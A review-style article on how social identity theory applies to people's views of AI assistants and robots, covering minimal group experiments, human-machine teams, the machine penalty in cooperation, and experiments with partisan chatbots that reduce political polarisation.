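# Group identity between people and AI assistants: allies, outsiders and perceived partisanship

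## What social identity theory says, and how it applies to machines

People sort one another into groups they belong to and groups they do not, and this affects whom they trust and how they share things. Social psychologists call a group that a person counts as "us" an in-group, and one that the person counts as "them" an out-group. People can see machines as members of either. An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, is a conversational program built on a large language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text of its own. Someone who asks an assistant about a dispute, such as a strike or a quarrel between two departments at work, may see the assistant as an ally, an opponent or neither, and may take the same answer quite differently depending on which.

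Social identity theory, which Tajfel and Turner set out in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (1979), is the main account of this sorting. They argued that people draw part of their self-image from the groups they belong to, and therefore tend to favour those groups. They had human groups in mind, and some of their proposals fit machines badly. The theory grew out of experiments from around 1970 that showed how little it takes to make people favour a side.

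### The minimal group experiments

When Henri Tajfel began his experiments, a leading explanation of hostility between groups was that they competed for land, jobs or prizes. Tajfel wanted to know whether any hostility would remain if groups had nothing to compete for. *The Minimal Group Paradigm and its maximal impact in research* (Otten, 2016) reports that he planned to start with groups that meant as little as possible to their members, then add features until people began to discriminate. People discriminated in the first groups, before he had added anything.

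Tajfel, Billig, Bundy and Flament reported the original experiments in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (1971). The participants were 14 and 15 years old. In one version, the experimenters showed them pairs of abstract paintings and asked which they preferred. They then privately told each participant that they were in the "Klee" or the "Kandinsky" group, supposedly based on their preferences but actually at random. Nobody knew who else was in which group, and the groups never met. Each participant then divided money between two others, identified only by code number and group, and could never award any to themselves.

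They did this by choosing one column from a printed table of paired amounts. Brown (2011), in *Social Categorization and Prejudice*, reproduces two of these tables. Six of the 13 columns in one of them looked like this to a member of the Kandinsky group (the bottom row is simple subtraction and was not on the page):

| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points to a Kandinsky member | 19 | 16 | 13 | 12 | 10 | 7 |
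| Points to a Klee member | 25 | 19 | 13 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| Kandinsky lead | −6 | −3 | 0 | +1 | +3 | +6 |

A participant who only wanted the most for their own group would choose the left-hand column, which gives the Kandinsky member 19 points. That column also gets the most money out of the experimenters, 44 points in all, but the Klee member receives 25 of them. On average, Kandinsky participants chose between 13/13 and 12/11. They gave up six or seven points for their own member, and 18 to 21 points for the two recipients together, to turn a six-point deficit into a tie or a one-point lead.

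Fairness explains part of this result, since 13/13 is the fair choice, but it can't explain the choices in the other table that Brown reproduces. Every column in that table added up to 23, so the fairest choices were 12/11 and 11/12, but members of the Klee group on average picked between 14/9 and 13/10 in their own side's favour. People usually make some effort to be fair but still reliably give more to their own group. Tajfel and Turner thought that when participants favoured their own group, they cared more about increasing its lead over the other group than about increasing its profit. Otten finds this only in some instances.

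The basic effect has held up well. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes a 2025 study by Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup that found in-group favouritism in all 20 countries it covered, though it was much stronger in some than in others.

Researchers are less sure why people favour their own group. One rival explanation is self-interest, since participants may favour their own group because they expect its members to favour them back. *Social Identity Theory and Self-categorization Theory* (Hornsey, 2008) reviews mixed evidence on this point. Diehl (1990) told participants that the other group was treating them fairly, and they favoured their own group anyway. But when Karp and colleagues (1993) told participants that their own payoff did not depend on anyone else's allocations, the bias disappeared. If people favour their own group mainly because they expect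 favours in return, then counting an AI assistant as "one of us" should matter less, unless they also expect the assistant to treat them better for it.

### From label to loyalty

Tajfel and Turner explained these results as a sequence that starts with categorisation, in which people sort themselves and others into kinds. Sorting alone distorts judgement. In a 1963 experiment that Brown describes, Tajfel and Wilkes asked people to estimate the lengths of eight lines, each differing from the next by a little under 1 cm. When the four shorter lines were marked "A" and the four longer ones "B", people judged the gap between the longest A and the shortest B to be about 2 cm, twice its real size. Eiser (1971) found the same effect with opinions. He asked people to rate how permissive various statements about recreational drugs were. When he attributed half of the statements to one newspaper and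 half to another, the permissive and restrictive ones seemed further apart. An assistant's brand name could plausibly exaggerate the differences between its statements and those from other sources in the same way.

The next step is identification, in which a person accepts the category as part of who they are, rather than just being put in it by somebody else. The step after that is comparison. A group is only good or bad relative to other groups, so people who want to think well of themselves have a reason to want their group to come out ahead of a relevant rival. Money was the only thing to compare in the Kandinsky table, which on this account is why participants would accept less money for their own group to put it further ahead of the other.

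The evidence is weakest for the self-esteem part of the argument. In *Social Identity Theory*, a critical review, Rupert Brown (2000) cites a count by Rubin and Hewstone in which 9 of 12 tests supported the idea that favouring one's own group raises self-esteem, but only 3 of 19 supported the idea that low self-esteem makes people favour their group more.

People who identify more strongly with a group tend to favour it more, but only slightly. Across the 14 studies in a survey by Hinkle and Brown (1990), the overall correlation between identification and bias was +0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. About 64% of the correlations were positive, and those averaged only +0.24. A later analysis of 15 tests found a correlation of +0.23, which means that differences in identification account for roughly 5% of the differences in bias. Turner replied that the theory never predicted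 a simple link, because favouring one's own group is only one of several ways to feel good about it, and Hornsey reports that the field has largely come to accept this. Brown is less convinced, since the prediction seems to follow from the theory's premises. Either way, knowing only that someone is a committed Democrat or Republican is a poor basis for predicting how they will treat an assistant that they place on the other side. The link also varies a lot between settings, and in some it is much stronger. For example, when researchers studied English ferry passengers' attitudes to the French during a blockade by French fishermen, identification was the most consistent predictor of hostility that they had.

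### Which identity counts

Everyone belongs to many groups at once. After Tajfel's death in 1982, Turner and other colleagues developed self-categorisation theory to explain which membership matters at a given moment. Hornsey describes three levels at which people can think of themselves: as human beings, as members of a particular group, or as individuals distinct from others. The more someone thinks of themselves at one level, the less they do so at the others.

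Whether people think in terms of a particular identity depends on how easily it comes to mind and how well it fits. An identity comes to mind easily when something in the situation is a reminder of it or when the person uses it often. It fits when the differences people can see between groups are large compared with the differences inside them. Suppose two Democrats and two Republicans rate a proposal from 0 to 10. If the Democrats give it 2 and 3 and the Republicans 7 and 8, the average difference across party lines is 5 and the average difference within a party is 1, a ratio of 5, so party fits very well. If the Democrats give 2 and 8 and the Republicans 3 and 7, the ratio falls to 0.6 and party explains none of the difference in ratings. The same four people could produce both patterns if the first proposal concerned abortion and the second concerned office parking rules. How people see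 a group also depends on what they compare it with. Australians described Americans differently when researchers added Iraq as a second country to compare.

When people have a group category in mind, they see themselves and others less as individuals and more as interchangeable examples of it. They also treat their own group's norms as information about what is true or appropriate, and the members who best embody the group have the most influence over the rest. This is the main reason the theory predicts that seeing someone as an insider or outsider affects persuasion as well as liking.

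Group identities nest, so a wider identity can include rival groups. In *Reducing intergroup bias*, Gaertner (1989) found that bias fell when members of two groups came to see themselves as one group, mainly because they liked the former outsiders more. Getting people to see everyone as separate individuals also reduced bias, but mainly by making them like their former fellow members less. Brown warns that real groups, especially minorities, may resist giving up their own identity for a larger one. A wider group also still has outsiders. A Democrat and a Republican who think of themselves as fellow humans share a group that excludes an AI assistant.

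### Measuring how parties feel about each other

In political science, affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and how warmly they feel toward the opposing party, or out-party. Because it concerns feelings, it can grow without the two sides moving further apart on policy. Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, a survey question in which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

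Suppose a Democrat rates Democrats at 75 and Republicans at 30, a gap of 45 points. If she answers 75 and 20 a year later, the gap has grown to 55 because she feels colder toward Republicans. The gap would also reach 55 if she answered 85 and 30, having only warmed to her own party. If she answered 60 and 30, the gap would shrink to 30, but she would like Republicans no better than before. When researchers report only the change in the gap, readers can't tell which rating moved.

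The subtraction suits the United States, which has two main parties and produces most of the political research on AI assistants. In a country with six parties, researchers have to decide which out-parties to count and how to weight them.

Social identity theory explains favouring one's own side better than it explains real hostility, as critics have long said. Otten notes that bias between minimal groups appears mostly when people hand out rewards or judge good qualities, and that a bare label has no reliable effect when they hand out punishments. Later tests of that asymmetry have had mixed results, according to Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues. Partisan dislike presumably needs more than a label, such as a history of conflict or a belief that the other side is dangerous.

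### Carrying the theory over to machines

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues argued that people apply to computers the social rules they use with each other, even though they know computers are not people. This claim, known as "computers are social actors", is the usual basis for extending theories about people to machines. *The Media Equation and team formation* (Johnson and Gardner, 2007) describes how researchers tested it. They took an established finding about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a computer, and reran the experiment to see whether the finding held. It often did. For example, people responded to flattery from a computer, and they applied gender stereotypes to it depending on whether its voice was male or female.

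When asked afterwards, participants strongly denied that they would ever behave this way. Johnson and Gardner therefore favour mindlessness as the explanation, meaning that a machine that uses words, responds to what came before and fills a human role sets off social habits without the person stopping to think. Sundar and Nass found evidence against a competing explanation, that people are reacting to the programmer behind the machine. Participants who believed they were dealing with a computer behaved differently from those who believed they were dealing with a person through one. This result may not apply to present-day assistants, because many users know which company made their assistant and have views about that company, whereas the participants had little reason to hold an opinion about whoever wrote the software.

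Reactions to computers were also generally weaker. Lee and Nass (1998) found that participants showed group attitudes and behaviour whether they believed their partner was a computer or a person, but more strongly with a person. This older work can't provide a precise effect size for ChatGPT, because today's assistants offer far more human-like cues than the programs in those studies, and users have had time to get used to them. Familiarity might not weaken the effect, though. In a 2004 study by Johnson, Gardner and Wiles, experienced computer users responded to a computer's flattery as people respond to flattery from each other, while inexperienced users did not.

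*Social Identity in Human-Agent Interaction* (Seaborn, 2025), a primer for researchers and designers of robots and chatbots, cautiously applies social identity theory to machines. Seaborn proposes that any human-like agent will set off group processes in the person using it, but that at present these run almost entirely one way. In her view, machines do not think for themselves and so cannot place themselves in a group; users, designers and owners give them whatever identity they have. Tajfel and Turner defined a group as people who see themselves as members and whom others also see as members. On Seaborn's account, an assistant can meet only the second condition. It can produce the words "as a fellow Republican", but only because of its training or a person's instructions.

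Seaborn's principles are proposals drawn from the theory and illustrated with studies, not test results. Whether current models have anything like a conception of themselves is disputed, but much of the theory applies either way, because the user does the categorising, identifying and comparing. The parts that need two participants, such as mutual loyalty or members negotiating what their group stands for, are doubtful. Seaborn also points out that the theory offers little on encounters across the widest boundary, between humans and non-humans. Similarity alone also doesn't predict acceptance. In a study she cites by Edwards and colleagues (2019), students in their twenties perceived an AI instructor as an older adult, which should have made it an outsider to all of them. Those in their late twenties still tended to accept it as a credible mentor, but the younger ones were less convinced.

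### Team, human or machine, party

A user can see an AI assistant as "us" or "them" on several grounds, and three of these raise quite different problems. One is team membership, which depends on a shared task. The assistant is on the user's side if it seems to work for that side and to win or lose with it. Experimenters can create teams by simple assignment, much as Tajfel created groups with the two painters, and several have put people in teams with machines.

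The line between humans and machines can't be assigned in that way. An assistant is outside the human group from the start, but how much the user cares about this varies. Many people will rarely think of "human" as a group they belong to until something, such as a threat to their job, makes the contrast with machines hard to ignore.

Party is the most indirect of these dividing lines, because an assistant cannot vote or register with a party. Users have to infer its side from its answers, a label someone has given it, or their beliefs about its maker. In a two-party system like the American one, they may easily take criticism of one party as support for the other. A user can also see an assistant as part of their group on one line and outside it on another. For example, a Republican programmer might treat an assistant as a teammate while fixing code, then ask it about gun control and decide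 that it sides with the Democrats.

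## Teammate or outsider: how people place a machine in a group

Tajfel's participants favoured their own side on the basis of a meaningless label, but everyone on both sides was human. People seem to need more than a label to treat a computer as a teammate. In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) tried to put a person and a computer on the same team by giving them the same team name or by making the person's result depend on the computer's, and only the second method worked.

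### Shared names and shared results

The 56 undergraduate participants ranked 12 objects, such as a flashlight and a bottle of salt tablets, by how much each would help someone stranded in a desert. Each participant then discussed them with a computer and ranked them again. The experimenters told half the participants that they were on the "blue team" with the "blue computer", and the other half that they were "blue individuals" working with a "green computer". Separately, they told half that they would get the same evaluation as the computer, and half that they would be evaluated only on their own work. The computer displayed identical comments in all conditions, and a fixed rule derived its ranking from the participant's own (an object in second place moved to fifth, for instance), so everyone faced the same amount of disagreement.

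The shared evaluation affected all seven of Nass and colleagues' measures. Participants who expected it felt more like part of a team with the computer and saw it as more similar to themselves. They described themselves as more cooperative and more open to influence, thought the computer's information was better and friendlier, and moved their final rankings closer to the computer's. The team name had no detectable effect on any measure, with or without the shared evaluation.

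This is hard to reconcile with the minimal group result. Nass and colleagues suggest that a label might only have an effect when it leads people to expect shared consequences, and that it might have no effect between humans either if the experimenter ruled those out. That would fit Karp's finding that in-group bias disappeared once participants' payoffs no longer depended on others.

The two experiments may also have measured different things. The Klee and Kandinsky groups were rivals, and participants had to choose between a member of each, whereas the blue team had no rival. A label might sway a choice between two strangers without changing anyone's mind about salt tablets. However, Nass and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment by Wilder in which badges and a sign on the door made people more receptive to messages from human teammates, although the messages were the same for everyone. Labels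 can therefore affect persuasion between people, so their failure to do so with a computer still needs explaining.

It may also be a false negative, because 56 people is a small sample. With 28 people on each side of the comparison, the shared evaluation moved final rankings by about 0.9 standard deviations, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.4, a wide range but entirely above zero. The researchers argue that the sample size can't explain why the label showed no effect, since its test statistics were all below 1. This seems too confident, because with groups this small, their conformity result is also compatible with a label effect of around half a standard deviation, which would be large enough to matter. The seven positive results are also less impressive than they sound, because the measures overlap. Two of the three questions behind the cooperation score also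 count toward the openness score.

A later attempt, *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction* (Johnson and Gardner, 2005), got a different result. Sixty students worked alone, in teams of people, or in teams that officially included the computers. Over the whole sample, this made no significant difference to anything the researchers measured. They then looked separately at the 28 students with the most computer experience. In that group, students with a computer on their team rated the computer's information lower than students working alone did (4.6 on average, against 6.1), and ended up further from its suggestions on both tasks.

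Johnson and Gardner had predicted the opposite. After seeing the data, they suggested a "black sheep effect", in which people judge a disappointing member of their own group more harshly than a disappointing outsider. That explanation rests on about nine people per condition. But they were testing minimal categorisation and not a shared grade, so their result is consistent with the 1996 experiment on one point, that calling a computer a teammate doesn't by itself make people listen to it.

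### Robots as teammates

Experiments with robots have produced much stronger loyalty. *Sharing a work team with robots* (2020) points to evidence, including work by Fraune, Šabanović and Smith, that people prefer robots to humans when the humans belong to the other group. Some of this evidence comes from a game in which mixed teams of people and robots compete to guess the price of items such as a watch or a couch. Each team is scored on the average of its guesses, so teammates win or lose together. After each round, someone on the winning team decides how loud a blast of noise each player will hear. Every player must get a different volume, so choosing a quieter blast for a robot means choosing a louder one for a person. The experimenters tell participants that the robots find the noise about as unpleasant as humans do.

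In a study with 102 participants, people favoured teammates over opponents and humans over robots, but team mattered more, so they treated robots on their own team better than humans on the other team. This held whether humans or robots were the majority on their side. In another version, with 81 participants, some teams had humanoid robots that talked and others had disc-shaped robots that only beeped. Participants still gave their own robots softer noise than they gave the opposing humans, and they treated human teammates best.

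These teams had matching armbands, a shared outcome and an opponent, so it's hard to say which produced the loyalty. The shared outcome is a good guess, given the 1996 finding. Direct competition probably helped too, but few people are competing against a rival team when they use an AI assistant.

Steain, Stanton and Stevens (2019), in *The black sheep effect*, tested whether belonging to a person's group can also count against a robot. Psychology students in Australia watched three cups shuffle on a screen and tried to track the one hiding an object, with advice from two identical-looking robots. "Psyc Bot" supposedly ran an algorithm written by psychologists at the students' own university, and "Eng Bot" one written by engineers in Cape Town. A hidden experimenter actually controlled both. In a preliminary experiment with 18 students, 15 chose Psyc Bot when they had to pick a robot for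 a further task, and on average the students sat 14 cm closer to it. They were no more likely to change an answer on its advice than on Eng Bot's.

In the main experiment, 72 students worked with two robots, one right in 90% of trials and the other in 70%. After the game, students rated a weak Psyc Bot as less intelligent, trustworthy and warm than a weak Eng Bot, as the black sheep effect predicts. During the game, however, they took less advice from a weak Eng Bot than from a strong one, while Psyc Bot's accuracy made no significant difference to how much of its advice they took. If the same happened with AI assistants, people would complain more about a weak assistant if they saw it as one of their own, but would keep following its advice.

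The students may not have been punishing failure, though. They never found out which answers were correct, so they could only notice that the weaker robot disagreed with them more often. They also sat further from a weak Psyc Bot than from Eng Bot, which Steain and colleagues count as evidence of the effect. But whenever one robot was weak, the other was strong, so the students may have preferred the better robot.

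People might also trust a robot before they count it as a member of their group. Oberhofer (2025), in *I Trust You So You are Part of Our Team*, studied 18 teams, each with three people and a social robot. People's trust in their group seemed to extend to the robot. Those who trusted the robot then saw its actions as better for the group, which made them more inclined to see it as a member. Eighteen teams are too few to establish a sequence with this many steps, especially since people in the same team influence each other. Other evidence on whether close-knit groups accept robots is contradictory. Still, the same thing could plausibly happen in an office where colleagues who trust each other start using an assistant together.

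All of this evidence comes from robots or from older computers displaying prewritten text. Applying it to an AI assistant takes some guesswork, mainly because it is less obvious what the user and the assistant would share. Nass and colleagues thought designers could get the effects of a team just by reminding people how much they depend on the computer, as they do in almost any task done on one. But that dependence can be one-sided. Participants in the 1996 study believed that the computer would get a grade, whereas Claude loses nothing if someone misses out on a job because of a letter it drafted.

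### Teammate or extension of the user

These experiments are based on the assumption that a machine on someone's side is a kind of fellow member. It could instead be more like a part of the person. The consumer researcher Russell Belk argued in the 1980s that people treat their possessions as part of themselves. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further and argued that a notebook could literally be part of someone's memory, if the person relied on it the way others rely on their brains. On this view, an assistant that someone uses to write every email would be part of that person rather than a colleague.

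Present machines may be poorly equipped to be members of a group. Nass had found that computers could be teammates, but *Sharing a work team with robots* quotes a 2007 prediction by Groom and Nass that human teams will reject robots because robots lack a sense of self and human-like mental models. A machine needs neither of these to serve as an extension of its user.

The two views lead to different predictions about how users respond to mistakes and persuasion. If an assistant is a teammate, a user who catches it in a mistake should blame it, and perhaps judge it more harshly than an outsider. If it is an extension of the user, the mistake should feel more like their own, and they might defend it. People can notice that a teammate is trying to convince them, but an argument the assistant adds to their own draft may not seem to come from anyone else. If the assistant is an extension, other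 people should also see it as being on its user's side whatever it writes, much as they would see the user's notes.

The results so far don't settle the question. Participants who shared an evaluation with the 1996 computer saw it as more similar to themselves, which both views would predict. The experimenters had also given the person and the computer separate screens and separate rankings, so it is hard to see the computer as anything but a second party. The harsh ratings of Psyc Bot look more like the treatment of a group member. But research on 44 human–robot teams found evidence that a bond between a person and their robot can split the team into subgroups, so a robot might strengthen one member's position without becoming a member of the whole group. The answer may also depend on the task, since asking an assistant to tidy up a paragraph is using a tool, while asking it whether to take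 a job offer is closer to consulting a person.

### Humans on one side, machines on the other

A machine can be on a person's team and still be an outsider because it isn't human. Researchers usually measure the effect of this by having people share money, or cooperate, with partners they believe to be human or artificial. People tend to cooperate less with the artificial ones, a pattern that *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) calls the "machine penalty".

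Four experiments in *Social Categorization and Cooperation between Humans and Computers* (de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch, 2014) tested whether a second group membership could cancel out this penalty. The first measured the penalty alone. Each of 47 participants had 20 lottery tickets and could give any number to a partner. They gave 33% of their tickets to partners they believed were human and 15% to partners they believed were computer programs. But the experimenters had explained that nobody would get the prize if a program won the lottery, so participants had a good reason to give programs fewer tickets even if they felt no loyalty to humans.

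The next experiment gave partners a virtual face, either of the participant's own ethnicity or of another. The 184 participants gave 23% to partners with a face of their own ethnicity and 13% to the rest. They gave 21% to humans and 15% to programs. The face's ethnicity therefore made a difference of 10 percentage points, compared with 6 for whether the partner was supposedly human. Participants favored their own ethnicity about as strongly among programs as among humans.

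The researchers then tied people's payoffs together. Each of 116 participants belonged to a group of three, alongside another group of three, and had 30 tickets to keep or invest. A ticket invested in the participant's own group became 2.5 tickets, split three ways. A ticket invested in everyone became 4, split six ways. Choosing the group over everyone therefore earned the group 2.5 tickets instead of 2, and cost the other group 2. de Melo and colleagues measured bias as the percentage of tickets that people invested in their own group minus the percentage they invested in everyone:

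| Partners in own group | Members of other group | Bias toward own group (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Humans | 12.6 |
| Programs | Programs | 14.3 |
| Humans | Programs | 7.8 |
| Programs | Humans | 0.7 |

Bias almost disappeared (0.7) only when people had programs as partners and humans on the other side. De Melo and colleagues take this to mean that loyalty to the group and loyalty to humans cancelled out. That's plausible, but the figures are noisy, and the true value in that condition could be anything from about −10 to +11. Also, if the two loyalties added together, bias should have been largest when people had human partners and faced programs, but it was only 7.8 there. In the last experiment, with 47 people, participants favoured programs that shared their group and ethnicity over humans who shared neither, but this result only just reached statistical significance.

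*Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (de Melo and Terada, 2019) gives better evidence from a larger experiment. In it, 945 people in the United States and Japan played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Every partner was the same script, which opened with a betrayal and then copied the participant's last move. When the partner's face was typical of the other country, participants cooperated in 41% of rounds with supposed humans and 34% with supposed machines. When the face was typical of their own country, the two rates did not differ significantly.

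The partner's expressions mattered more than whether it was human. People cooperated about 45% of the time with partners that showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting them, compared with 29% for partners that did the reverse. When a partner from the other country showed the cooperative expressions, people no longer treated humans and machines significantly differently.

People cooperated more with machines that had a face from their own culture, but the gap between machines and humans may have closed partly because people were less generous to humans from their own culture. When partners showed no emotion, people tended to cooperate less with those humans than with humans from the other culture. de Melo and Terada think some participants may have been overcompensating to avoid seeming racist.

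People apply gender to machines, as well as nationality and ethnicity. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, 2025), 402 people played a prisoner's dilemma with partners labelled as human or AI and given different genders. The gender label affected how people cooperated. People could therefore place an AI assistant in several groups based on its name, voice and accent, before it says anything of substance.

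It's less clear whether good behaviour can overcome the machine label. In another repeated prisoner's dilemma, bots got more cooperation out of people than humans did, but they lost this advantage when the experimenters disclosed that they were bots. People stayed biased against them even after experiencing their cooperation. The evidence may be more encouraging for larger groups. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* concludes that behaviour, not identity, drives cooperation in groups that mix people and AI agents. It also points out that most research on the machine penalty looks at pairs, which leaves out the shared expectations that form when people can see what a whole group is doing.

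### What capable machines do to the human group

Machines may also change what people think the human group stands for. According to social identity theory, when a group is losing ground on a quality it used to be proud of, its members can protect their self-image by deciding that the quality matters less. Theorists call this social creativity. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, tested whether people do this when machines seem able to think.

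In the first experiment, some of the 240 participants read that robots such as ChatGPT and Ernie Bot (a Chinese chatbot) had reached a remarkable level of agency, meaning the capacity to think and act. Others read that robots were still in their infancy, with examples including a robot vacuum cleaner, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated whether abilities like planning and communication were more essential for robots (1) or for humans (7). The average was 4.65 among those who read about capable robots, 5.20 among those who read about limited ones, and 5.01 in the control group. Only the group that read about capable robots differed significantly from the control group.

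A second experiment, with 350 people, repeated this result and measured how much people felt the line between humans and machines was blurring. This feeling averaged 5.10 on a scale from 1 to 7 after the text about capable robots and 4.09 after the other text. Xu and colleagues found that this feeling accounted for the change in what people considered essential, and a third experiment, which manipulated the feeling directly, supported this.

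The rating scale makes the results harder to interpret because it puts humans and robots at opposite ends. Someone who has just read that ChatGPT is excellent at planning might decide that planning is essential for robots, and would then have to give a lower number even if they thought it just as important in people as before. So the experiments show that people associate thinking less exclusively with humans, but it's less certain that they value it less. Because the materials named ChatGPT, the experiments are more relevant to AI assistants than most of the robot research. *Artefacts of Change*, a philosophical paper about humanoid robots, also predicts that people will keep searching for new features that set humans apart, but raises the possibility that they will instead come to see human nature as more mechanical.

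A stronger sense of being human might also make people kinder to each other. Gaertner found that bias falls when two groups come to see themselves as one. In *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) argue that robots could have this effect by giving all humans an outsider to contrast themselves with. Their six studies had 3,312 participants in total. In the first, people who were more anxious about robots were slightly less prejudiced toward other groups of humans, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.25.

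In the second study, 323 people read either an article titled "Robots: Here to Stay?", about robots taking human jobs, or one titled "Robots: Just a Fad?". Those who read that robots were here to stay reported less anxiety about immigrants and people of other races, religions and sexual orientations, and objected to fewer of these groups as neighbours. The differences were about a fifth of a standard deviation and barely significant. There was no neutral article, so the fad article might have raised prejudice rather than the other article lowering it.

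The later studies addressed some of this. The third replaced the articles with a subtle mention of robots in a questionnaire, and participants became more accepting of outsiders as leaders and family members. In the fourth, thinking about robots led people to divide wages more equally between their own group and others in a simulated economy. The last two found that the effect worked through "panhumanism", a feeling of closeness to all humans. The outgroups in the first three studies were racial, religious, sexual and national, so those studies don't show whether a Democrat who reads about robots would feel warmer toward Republicans.

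However, the Institute for the Future of Work's *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced?* notes that Jackson and colleagues also found high levels of prejudice in the countries that are automating fastest. Their explanation is that if jobs just gradually disappear, people compete for the ones that remain and may blame each other, but if people can see a robot doing the work, they have a common rival. The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears* describes the first effect, with job losses straining relations between native-born workers and immigrants. An AI assistant could fit either case, because people can see it doing the work, but it can also take over parts of many jobs without visibly replacing anyone.

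The contrast effect also requires machines to seem very different from people. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* describes research on the opposite case, AI that appears to have emotions. The researchers theorize that people see such a machine as closer to human but still as having less of a mind, and that this makes other people seem less human to them. If both effects are real, a factory robot could bring people together, while a chatbot that talks about its feelings could push them apart.

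### Why an outsider might seem impartial

Being an outsider can be an advantage in a dispute between two groups of humans. A machine has no relatives on either side, and it can't vote or lose its job. People also tend to associate computers with rules and calculation. Communication researchers use the term "machine heuristic" for the resulting mental shortcut, in which people notice that a source is a machine and conclude, without checking, that it is accurate and unbiased. The idea belongs to the MAIN model, which the textbook chapter *Teaming with Machines* presents alongside "computers are social actors" as an account of how people deal with complex machines. (MAIN stands for modality, agency, interactivity and navigability, the features of a technology that are supposed to trigger such shortcuts.)

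The two accounts have conflicting implications for design. Human-like cues should make people treat an assistant more like a person, but they may also make it less obviously a machine. A warm, chatty assistant could therefore seem less impartial than a dull one.

Lower cooperation with machines doesn't count against the heuristic, because people can consider a machine fair without wanting to cooperate with it. To test the heuristic properly, researchers would show both sides of a dispute the same verdict, attribute it to a person or a machine, and ask how fair it was. The experiments with teams and robots provide only indirect evidence. The experienced students in Johnson and Gardner's study thought more highly of the computer's information when the computer wasn't on their team. This fits the idea that outsiders have more credibility, but the result is fragile.

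The shell game suggests that people don't simply assume machines are right. Steain and colleagues found that the 18 students changed their answer 54% of the time when both robots agreed on a different one. When the robots disagreed with the student and with each other, the students never changed their answer. They seem to have counted the robots as two separate votes and given little weight to one robot alone.

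People may also doubt a machine's impartiality when they see machines as having a side of their own. *Scammed by robots* warns that people can interpret cooperation between robots as deliberate deception, even when the robots are very simple. An AI assistant would hardly look neutral in a dispute about whether AI should replace call-centre workers.

Perhaps the biggest problem for the heuristic is that people can assign a machine to the group that made it. Psyc Bot and Eng Bot differed only in a story about who had written the algorithm, and that was enough for most students to prefer the one from their own university. Steain and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people cooperated more with a robot when its programmers shared their nationality. A machine with no stake in a dispute can still seem partial if people think the company behind it has one.

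## Chatbots that speak as a Democrat or a Republican

Users usually have to guess which political side an AI assistant is on, if any. But developers can openly align a chatbot with a party. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* reports tests of two overtly political chatbots alongside five mainstream ones.

Researchers have built similar bots to study contact between the parties. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1954 that contact between groups can reduce prejudice under the right conditions. In politics, contact has had inconsistent results, and the reason is hard to identify because party and opinion are usually linked. A Democrat who meets a Republican usually also meets someone who disagrees about abortion or taxes. With a chatbot, experimenters can separate party from opinion, for example by having it speak as a Republican who wants stricter gun laws.

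### Agreement from the other party

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, varied party and opinion independently. In September 2025, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue they cared about and wrote a few sentences explaining their position. A language model condensed this into one statement, which participants could correct. Participants rated how much they agreed with the statement, guessed how much Democrats and Republicans would agree with it, and rated both parties on a feeling thermometer. On average they gave their own party 74 points and the other party 27, so affective polarisation, the gap between the two ratings, was about 47.5 points.

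Each participant then had up to four exchanges with a chatbot that spoke for one of the parties. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned the chatbot's party and whether it agreed with the participant, which made four versions. Its opening message stated both, for example "From the viewpoint of many Republicans, I agree with you." A Democrat who opposed tariffs could therefore get a Democratic or Republican chatbot that either opposed or supported them.

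Afterwards, participants rated everything again. Kim and colleagues used the agreeing bot from the participant's own party as the baseline, because most political talk is between people who already agree. This is how the other three versions compared with it, in thermometer points (each column is a separate estimate, so the rows don't add up exactly):

| Chatbot | Warmth toward own party | Warmth toward out-party | Gap between the two |
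|---|---|---|---|
| Out-party, agrees | −1.0 | +4.3 | −5.3 |
| Own party, disagrees | −2.3 | +0.9 (not significant) | −3.1 |
| Out-party, disagrees | −0.7 (not significant) | +2.3 | −3.0 |

The agreeing bot from the out-party had the largest effect, shrinking the gap by 5.29 points, or 11%, mostly by making people warmer toward the out-party. The disagreeing bot from people's own party shrank the gap by 3.12 points, or 7%, mainly by making them cooler toward their own party, and had no detectable effect on how much they liked the out-party. Anyone who wants the parties to get along would probably count only the warming as a success.

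People's ideas of where the parties stood changed in a similar way. They placed the out-party about 11 points closer to their own view on a 100-point scale after talking to an out-party bot that agreed with them, and placed their own party about 5 points further away after talking to a bot from that party that disagreed. Their own positions did not move detectably overall, so people can come to feel differently about a party without changing their minds about the issue. Some subgroups did shift a little. For example, Democrats who talked to a disagreeing Democratic bot moved about 2.6 points toward the middle, while people who discussed the economy with an agreeing out-party bot moved about 3.6 points away from the middle.

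Participants were less satisfied with these conversations than with the baseline one, by 0.80 points on a five-point scale for the disagreeing own-party bot and 0.28 points for the agreeing out-party bot. They also trusted AI less after both. This would be a problem for anyone offering such conversations to the public, since an app that speaks for the user's own party and agrees with them would be more pleasant to use.

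The effects mostly didn't last. At least four weeks later, 1,627 of the participants took what looked like an unrelated survey, and their feelings toward the parties no longer differed detectably between the four groups. The only effect to survive correction for the number of tests was that people who had talked to a disagreeing bot from their own party still saw that party as about 4 points further from their own view. Kim and colleagues note that a two-point change in affective polarisation equals about three years of rising animosity in the United States. That comparison makes the 5.29-point effect sound large, but animosity that builds over years doesn't usually return within a month.

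### Surprise or agreement

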